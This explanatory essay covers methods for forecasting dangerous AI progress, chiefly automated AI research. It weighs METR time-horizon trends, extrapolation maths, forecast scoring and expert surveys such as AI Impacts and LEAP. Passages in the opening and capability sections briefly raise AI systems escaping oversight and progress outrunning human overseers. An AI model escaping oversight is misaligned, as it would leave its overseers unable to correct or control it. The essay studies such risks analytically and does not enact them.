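# Weighing expert judgement against capability trends in forecasts of risky AI developments

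## Two kinds of evidence about risky AI developments

People who forecast dangerous developments in artificial intelligence (AI) use two kinds of evidence. The first is capability trends, which are measurements of what AI systems can do over time that a forecaster can extend into the future. The second is expert judgement, a forecast based on a knowledgeable person's assessment rather than a fixed formula; intuition is its unaided, informal version. Governments use these forecasts to decide which laws and institutions they will need, and AI companies use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Forecasts based on trends and those based on expert judgement often give different dates, and experts disagree a great deal with one another.

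A government or an AI company may have to decide today whether to prepare for AI systems that do AI research without human help. Companies have already automated part of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies have released. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI systems completed on their own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. The worry is a feedback loop in which systems that do research well help build better systems, which then do more of the research. Chan and colleagues think this could compress years of progress into months, too fast for human overseers or legislators to follow.

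Deciding when to act is hard because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, as Chan and colleagues point out, and the warning may be shorter. They extend the recent trend in the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time) and find that AI systems would handle projects of several months by mid-2028. Their central estimates imply that once AI systems do all of the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, if no other bottleneck appears. That last estimate is uncertain because it depends on how much progress each extra unit of research effort produces, and for two of the three research areas behind it, the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would slow down instead. A government that waits for proof may therefore have no time left to legislate,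 but starting now may mean spending years preparing for something that comes in 2045 or never.

Waiting for experts to agree probably won't help. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes a workshop where specialists discussed this prospect but reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off. Their views rested on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not settle the dispute. An extreme acceleration might also be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. CSET still recommends preparing now, but that recommendation needs a separate argument, because nobody can prepare for everything that is hard to rule out.

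### What trends show and what experts know

Trends are useful evidence because anyone can check them. The measurements are usually public, so a sceptic can redraw the line and see whether separate trends, such as those in computing power, benchmark scores and time horizons, agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, rates the growth of computing power as a highly robust signal and predictions of specific years as a weak one. It also gives the standard objection that extrapolation assumes continuity, and so cannot predict a breakthrough or plateau.

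A trend also covers only what people have managed to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and produces the time horizon figures, recently asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for the government in the example because AI that does research without human help has to choose what to work on next, and most of the measured progress comes from tasks where a computer can check the answer.

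Experts can reason about what capability measurements leave out. Some also have information that outsiders lack, because companies often use new models internally before releasing them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside readers must take much of the assessment on trust. Even the people with access remained unsure, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

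People close to the work can also misjudge it. Sarma and colleagues recount a 2025 METR trial in which experienced software developers worked with and without AI tools. The developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% figure is only of historical interest, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is a reason for caution about researchers' reports of their own speed-up.

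### Probabilities and how to score them

Forecasters should use both kinds of evidence to produce a probability forecast, which is a number between 0 and 1 for an event that will either happen or not. A single outcome can't show that a forecast of 20% was wrong. But over many events, we can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in five of the events that a forecaster gave 20% should occur. Calibration is a fairly weak requirement. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

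The Brier score, which carries the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards forecasters for telling the rainy days from the dry ones. For one yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. An event that happens costs 0.81 to someone who gave it 10%, and 0.56 to someone who gave it 25%. If the event doesn't happen, the same two people pay 0.01 and 0.06. Forecasters gain nothing by shading their numbers: if the true chance is q, someone who states p should expect to pay (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and that sum is smallest when p equals q.

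The arithmetic also shows that one outcome settles little. The person at 10% wins every time the event fails to happen, and over a long series of similar questions comes out ahead if fewer than 17.5% of the events occur. It takes many questions with known answers to tell whether the rate is above or below 17.5%. Fully automated AI research is a single event that has not happened. Forecasters can build up a record on nearby questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee good calibration on long, vague ones.

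This makes it hard to decide whom to ask. Domain experts have professional knowledge of the subject, here AI, but mostly lack a forecasting record. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, but they mostly lack the technical knowledge. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one group against the other.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI progress in the next few years could compress six years of advances (equivalent to those from 2018 to 2024) into two. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. If it happens, the squared error will be 0.64 for the experts and 0.85 for the superforecasters; if it doesn't, both errors will be close to zero. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the supposition that AI systems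 outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. This conditional estimate is more useful for planning because capability trends can help predict when AI systems will manage such projects, so judgement is needed only for what would follow.

### Capability, use and harm

Scoring a forecast also requires an event that somebody can check, and forecasts about AI often fail to distinguish between capability, use and harm. A capability exists once any system can do the task, even if that system is inside a single company. It is in use when people rely on it in real work. Harm is a separate event. Sarma and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions, with "societal transformation" as the last stage, and note that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

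The gaps between these events vary a lot. American factories took up electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. For automated AI research, the gap between capability and use could be very short, because the company that builds the system is also its first user. An outsider who waits for a public product would then miss both the capability and its first use. The gap between use and harm is much harder to estimate, since it depends on whether the systems escape oversight, how well the safeguards work and who controls the results.

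Some evidence suggests a large gap between benchmark capability and use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI systems handle in real work inside OpenAI and Google with the length that extrapolations from METR's benchmark would imply for matching models. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts METR's current doubling time for the 50% time horizon at about 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grows at that pace, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of about a year and a half. Even with that delay, a government that needs several years to prepare would be late. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and if that continues, the benchmark trend will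 become a less and less reliable guide to when companies can hand over their research to AI.

### The inside view and the outside view

People often map the older forecasting terms "inside view" and "outside view" onto experts and trends. Taking the inside view means predicting from the details of the case, while taking the outside view, also known as reference class forecasting, means looking at how similar cases turned out. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* gives an example that it credits to Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Someone who wants to know how long a team will need to design an academic curriculum can study the team and the curriculum, or look up how long earlier teams took.

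Equating trends with the outside view and expert judgement with the inside view doesn't fit very well, and the outside view is not reliably the more sober one. A LessWrong post, *Model Combination and Adjustment*, lists among its inside views a prediction from physics that the rise in the serial speed of computer chips would break down around 2005. Clock speeds did stop climbing steeply at about that time, and anyone who had simply extended the trend would have missed it. Automated AI research also has no obvious reference class. It may be like electrification, like earlier software tools, or like neither. In a review of older models of AI timelines, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that inside-view models gave earlier dates than outside-view ones, so forecasters who prefer different views can give quite different advice.

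Another LessWrong post, *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that people should stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view" because their meanings have drifted so far from reference classes. Its list of things that people call an inside view includes extending a trend with an argument for why that trend is the right one. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appears on the post's lists for both views.

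### Somebody has to choose the trend

That drift in vocabulary reflects a real difficulty in choosing where to start the trend line, and the starting date matters a great deal here. *METR Time Horizons*, also on LessWrong, puts growth in the time horizon at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. A three-month project takes one person roughly 500 working hours, which is a little over four doublings away. AI systems would reach that level in early 2028 at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, or in the spring of 2029 at the older pace of one every seven months. Chan and colleagues reach mid-2028 by extending only the trend since 2024, though they call such extrapolations tentative.

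It is also unclear which tasks the trend line should describe. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, and both suit reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) because a computer can verify the answers. Someone who applies the faster pace to all AI research is assuming that the rest of the work will speed up too. That may be right, but it is a judgement that can't be read off the graph.

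*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows one forecaster combining the two kinds of evidence. Cotra made two forecasts from the same trend, and they differed because of her judgement. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She could not tell whether the recent acceleration was real, so she raised her median guess to 24 hours. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range from 5 to 66, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is far closer to her first guess than to her second, though the comparison is loose because the tasks had changed in between.

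The government in the example therefore relies on expert judgement even when it uses the trend, because somebody with opinions about AI chose which trend line to draw. It can still ask which source has been more accurate on resolved questions, and how to combine the two into one probability. It also has to decide when a forecast that well-informed people dispute justifies paying for precautions now.

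## How capability trends are measured and extended

The best-known capability trend is METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take people. A two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters called the test behind the trend the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

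### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One task that takes about an hour is writing a program to convert data from one format to another, after inferring the conversion rules from examples. The longest take up to 30 hours.

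The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average. More than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. For 21 tasks the researchers had no human times and used their own estimates.

Each AI model attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a logistic curve for each model:

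p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, and in 2025 it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the model would be expected to complete about 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and 12% of tasks ten times as long.

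The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon depends more on which tasks a model can do than on luck in each attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

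To estimate the trend, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. According to the fitted line, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the doubling time.

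METR's researchers trust the trend's slope more than any single horizon. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together and the slope stays the same. An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports them. It allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One reason is that METR averages only the successful human attempts, although people failed at almost half of their attempts on the longer tasks. Counting the failures raises models' horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which might bias the slope.

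### Extending the line

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time, so the forecast is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon today, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time in the same units. With Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 figures of 27 hours and 3.6 months, a year contains 3.33 doublings, which multiply the horizon by about ten, to 272 hours. At the seven months that METR first reported in 2025, a year contains only 1.71 doublings and the result is 89 hours.

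The two forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year and more than nine after two. An error in the starting value is less serious because it doesn't grow over time. If the true horizon today is 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure, every forecast date falls 1.2 doublings later, or a little over four months at the faster pace. For someone planning several years ahead, the doubling time therefore matters more than whether the latest model's horizon is really 27 hours.

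Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend in 2025 and expected AI systems to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, systems would reach it around September 2027 at the current pace, or in about mid-2028 at the older, slower pace. Progress so far has been faster than this forecast, the first published for the trend.

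### Indices and benchmark scores

Human timing gives the time horizon a unit that people understand, but it also limits the measure to tasks that somebody has timed. A capabilities index does not need timed tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, as an application of item response theory, a set of statistical techniques used in standardised testing. In its simplest form, the theory gives each model a capability number and each test item a difficulty number, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. Estimating all these numbers together from the results puts models that took different tests on the same scale, provided that enough other models link the tests.

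The drawback is that the index's units mean nothing by themselves. A government told that the index will rise by ten points still doesn't know what AI systems will be able to do. Some forecasters therefore convert index scores into time horizons, which adds another source of error. Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google relies on such conversions, one of which puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. METR's measurements two months later reached 27 hours only at a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is normally several times shorter. Part of the gap in Naam's comparison may therefore come from the conversion.

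Forecasters who extend the trend on a single benchmark have to allow for the fact that scores can't go above 100%. If the best score rose from 10% to 20% last year, adding ten points a year gives 50% three years from now, while doubling every year gives an impossible 160%. A better method is to convert the score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), extend that in a straight line and convert back. The rise from 10% to 20% is 0.81 on this scale, and the same rise each year gives 36%, 56% and 74% over the next three years.

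Plotting scores in log-odds also makes progress near 0% and 100% easier to see. A rise from 2% to 4% and a rise from 96% to 98% are both 0.71 in log-odds, about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, but on a plain percentage chart they look like stagnation. The logistic model justifies this scale because it assumes that an AI model's chance of success depends on its capability minus the task's difficulty, so steady growth in capability produces a straight line in log-odds. This is only approximately true for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, and faulty questions can hold the best possible score below 100%.

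Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects to all such scales. Nobody has a unit of AI capability that represents the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for warming. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better. If Lewis is right, the question of whether AI capability is growing exponentially has no answer until somebody justifies the scale.

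Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and their curve predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This has little effect on the overall trend. When they estimated each model's general ability directly, without converting it to human time, the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's horizons, and they do not dispute the exponential growth.

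Lewis's objection matters less than it first appears for a government planning for automated AI research, because whether AI systems can do three-month projects doesn't depend on the scale of a chart. But the extrapolated date depends on whether task difficulty keeps rising with the time humans need, as it has so far. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will for tasks longer than those in METR's suite, since the relationship could flatten or steepen again.

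### When the tests run out

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the test includes tasks that the model usually fails. Once a model solves nearly everything, the test is close to saturation, and its estimates become very uncertain because a few failures on the longest tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Some also become less useful because their questions leak into training data.

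METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite enlarged to 228 tasks, in which the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes, but its upper bound is still about four times its lower bound. Analysts' choices also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

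The November update uses longer and harder tasks, which makes it difficult to join the new figures to the old ones. The February 2026 estimate, which led Cotra to raise her forecast, was about 12 hours. A rise from 12 hours to 27 in nine months is 1.2 doublings, or one every 7.7 months, less than half the pace that METR reports. This may just mean that the February estimate was too high, or that the new tasks are harder for their length. If the true February value was near the bottom of the estimate's uncertainty range, the rise would fit a doubling time of just under four months.

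Longer tests also take a lot of human time to build. Timing one person on a single 272-hour task would take almost seven weeks of full-time work. Nguyen and Fithian put the usual number of human attempts at about four per task. Four attempts at a 272-hour task would take more than 40% of the hours that Kwa and colleagues spent on their entire suite. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes reducing this work by inferring how long a task would take people from how AI models perform on it, after calibrating the link on tasks that people have already done. This could work well for new tests of familiar length. For much longer tasks, it has to assume that the link between human time and AI difficulty stays the same, which can't be tested without human times for those tasks.

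### Changes of slope

The doubling time also depends on which models and tasks go into the fit. METR's own estimates, in days, show how much:

| Models released | Original suite (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

The figures for 2019 onwards agree partly because METR reused the old results for the earliest models. In the other rows, the new tasks lowered the estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, which made the line steeper. For models since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises the implied growth in a year from tenfold to seventeenfold. METR considers the new suite better but says it measures a slightly different mixture of tasks.

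The change of slope in 2024 became clear only gradually. Kwa and colleagues (2025) noticed that o3 lay above the long-run line and suggested that progress might have sped up. A few months later, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* included a scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026, but METR's November figure shows no such slowdown.

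Whether the faster pace lasts depends on what caused it. If the cause is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, progress should not have sped up in areas where companies have used it less. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools that has not been a focus of such training. This fits the explanation, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. If training on checkable tasks gave a temporary boost, progress could slow again. It could also speed up further, since METR found signs at Anthropic that AI is accelerating AI research.

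A related worry is that every exponential trend eventually levels off, so some people would rather fit an S-curve. METR replies that the data show no slowdown yet, and that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. For models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date.

The data can't show whether the trend is exponential or an S-curve. An S-curve that passes through 27 hours today, starts with the same 3.6-month doubling time as the exponential, and levels off at 1,000 hours would have stood at 2.75 hours a year ago, compared with 2.68 for the exponential. That difference is far too small to measure when a single model's interval spans a factor of four. The S-curve reaches 219 hours in one year and 738 in two, while the exponential reaches 272 and 2,743. Jonas Moss, in a February 2026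 reanalysis that Nguyen and Fithian cite, also concluded that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories. An exponential is a reasonable default for the next year, but a forecaster who extends it much further needs some reason from outside the chart to think that the ceiling is far away.

### Work that a program cannot score

The *Transformer* article also objects that many people who share the chart use it to imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects the inference that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do any eight-hour job. METR's test tasks come mainly from software and related fields, and they are much tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and an automatic test at the end.

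To measure how much tidiness matters, Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. METR therefore accepts this criticism of the level of performance it measured, but defends the rate of improvement. In later work, METR found that models' performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

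Context also has a large effect on how long a task takes. On a small set of real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire two hours. If the same ratio holds for longer tasks, a 27-hour horizon corresponds to about 1.5 to 5.5 hours of work for an insider, which is the kind of worker an AI company would be replacing if it automated its research.

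Results outside software are mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the time horizons differed widely. But Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's finding that how long a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success in understanding videos, and to a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of paid work. In such fields a time horizon means little, although an index might still work.

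Many uses require a model that almost never fails, but METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. With a slope (β) of 0.86, the logistic curve puts the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, which would be eight minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. This estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where METR has the least confidence. The 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same.

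The November 2026 update includes tasks that call for judgement without clear feedback. Although METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" on that work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades show improvement, but they have no unit, and two grades a year apart can't give a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Choosing a research direction is one of those tasks, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. For now, forecasts of when AI systems will do it well have to rest mainly on expert judgement.

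## How AI experts are asked, and what distorts their answers

Two projects have repeatedly asked large groups of AI experts what they expect. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast, has surveyed a standing panel every month since the summer of 2025. Small changes in the questions can move the answers by decades, so a government relying on the answers needs to know how the pollsters got them.

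### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest of the four surveys in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They tried to reach everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, writing to about 18,500 working email addresses and offering $50 each, and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered only two of those venues and had 352 and 738 respondents. The 2024 survey had 1,580, but AI Impacts published its results only in 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", although the answers were more than a year old by then.

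Each respondent in these surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half say how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will happen within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average all the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, that year was 2047 in the 2023 survey. This date comes from the averaged curve and is not the median researcher's answer, though people often call it that.

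Other reasonable ways of processing the same answers give different years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that respondents typed numbers into boxes and never saw the curves fitted to their answers. The curves can't always pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% probability within 150 years, but the fitted curve was at 99.98% by that date. Such errors had little effect on the overall result, and the method of averaging had more. When Adamczewski combined the question about tasks with a similar one about occupations, and took the median probability at each date instead of the mean, the 50% point moved to 2073. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

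He is much more confident that a single year is a bad summary. In his analysis, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The respondents seem not to have known how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% chose "Not much" and only 10% chose "A lot".

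### The monthly panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much smaller, and the Forecasting Research Institute chose its members for their standing in their fields. At its launch the panel had about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, to compare the groups. Panelists give probabilities and explain their reasons in writing. Anyone can check the answers to many of the questions within a few years, and some forecasts have already failed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a coding benchmark on which, soon after the survey closed, a new model reached the level that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030.

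The panel's latest forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), made in April and May 2026, has a median year of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute has since asked about catastrophes and cybercrime for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and about health, wealth and happiness for *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

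The 2050 figure depends on a condition that is easy to overlook. Panelists first estimated the probability that, at some point before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80%. They then estimated the year, assuming this would happen. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median year gives about a 40% chance by 2050, though this is only a rough guide because the two medians come from separate answers. The experts put 75% of their conditional probability before 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s.

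LEAP's 2050 and the AI Impacts survey's 2047 are forecasts of different milestones by different groups, so the later date doesn't show that experts have become more sceptical. LEAP's definition is less demanding in some ways, since it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. But it also requires the system to be on sale and most of the panel to recognise it as AGI, which could happen some time after the capability exists. LEAP's panel also includes many economists and policy specialists, while the AI Impacts respondents are people who publish AI research.

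### What the wording does

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a change of wording moved the forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked about every task, and also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In both cases they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

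This 69-year gap is just as visible in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, so it isn't an artefact of the curves. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that machines would manage every task within 20 years, and a 2% chance that they would manage every occupation in that time. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think of concrete obstacles. Some may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupation", or have forecast adoption despite the instructions.

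The answer format has a smaller but still large effect. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point for tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weight the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. That is sensible, but the 2047 figure therefore depends on the decision to split the sample in half. Using only the first format would have produced a date around 2040, and using only the second would have produced one in the late 2050s.

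Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave numbers nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages. In *FAQ*, her reply to critics of the surveys, Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean something tiny. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. These are good reasons to think the researchers' answers would not fall by a factor of a million, but nobody has run that experiment on them.

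Wording effects would do less damage if journalists and officials always saw both versions. Adamczewski found that others had reported the tasks figure far more widely than the occupations figure. A reader who knows only the tasks figure would think that experts expect full automation within a generation, while the occupations figure alone would suggest that almost none of them expects to see it.

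### A vote share mistaken for a probability

LEAP's designers made a different kind of error in their first wave, in the summer of 2025. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. They then asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question had asked for the share of panelists who would choose that scenario, not its probability.

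Critics objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. One panelist might be sure that progress will be ambiguous and that a quarter of colleagues will call it rapid. Another might see a 25% chance of an explosion in AI capabilities so clear that everyone would call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both could answer 25%, though they disagree about what is coming.

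One of the researchers behind LEAP at first defended the wording, arguing that the institute can eventually check a forecast of what the panel will say and reward accurate forecasters, but has no obvious way to do that for a loose description of the world. That argument supports asking the question, but the critics had objected to how the institute described the answers. By early December 2025 the institute had changed its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate, but a government still lacks the probability it wanted, because nobody can derive one from the vote shares.

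The critics also disliked the choice of scenarios. Even "slow" progress included AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs that take around eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists had no slower option, so they may have assumed that this much progress was the minimum. The institute's researcher replied that "best match" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. But if panelists can't agree on what current systems do, their future votes will partly reflect how they read the descriptions.

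The 2026 question about AGI avoids the main error by asking for the probability that a majority will agree. It still depends on the panel's future opinions and on which definition panelists had in mind. A footnote to the institute's article describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher standard than the one in the main text.

### How quickly the answers change

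Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by one year in the previous six. The 50% date for all occupations moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. A change in who responded probably doesn't explain this, because respondents from the two original venues had much the same opinions as the full 2023 sample.

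ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys, so experts had reason to change their forecasts. But the same respondents hardly changed their forecasts for particular tasks. On the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. For a task expected within a decade, one year is roughly a tenth of the remaining time, whereas the forecast for when machines could do every task fell by about a third, from 37 years away to 24. Respondents seem to have had fairly definite expectations about tasks such as folding laundry, but only a loose impression of when machines would do everything, which a year of prominent AI releases could easily shift. That doesn't mean the shift was a mistake, and its direction may well have been right.

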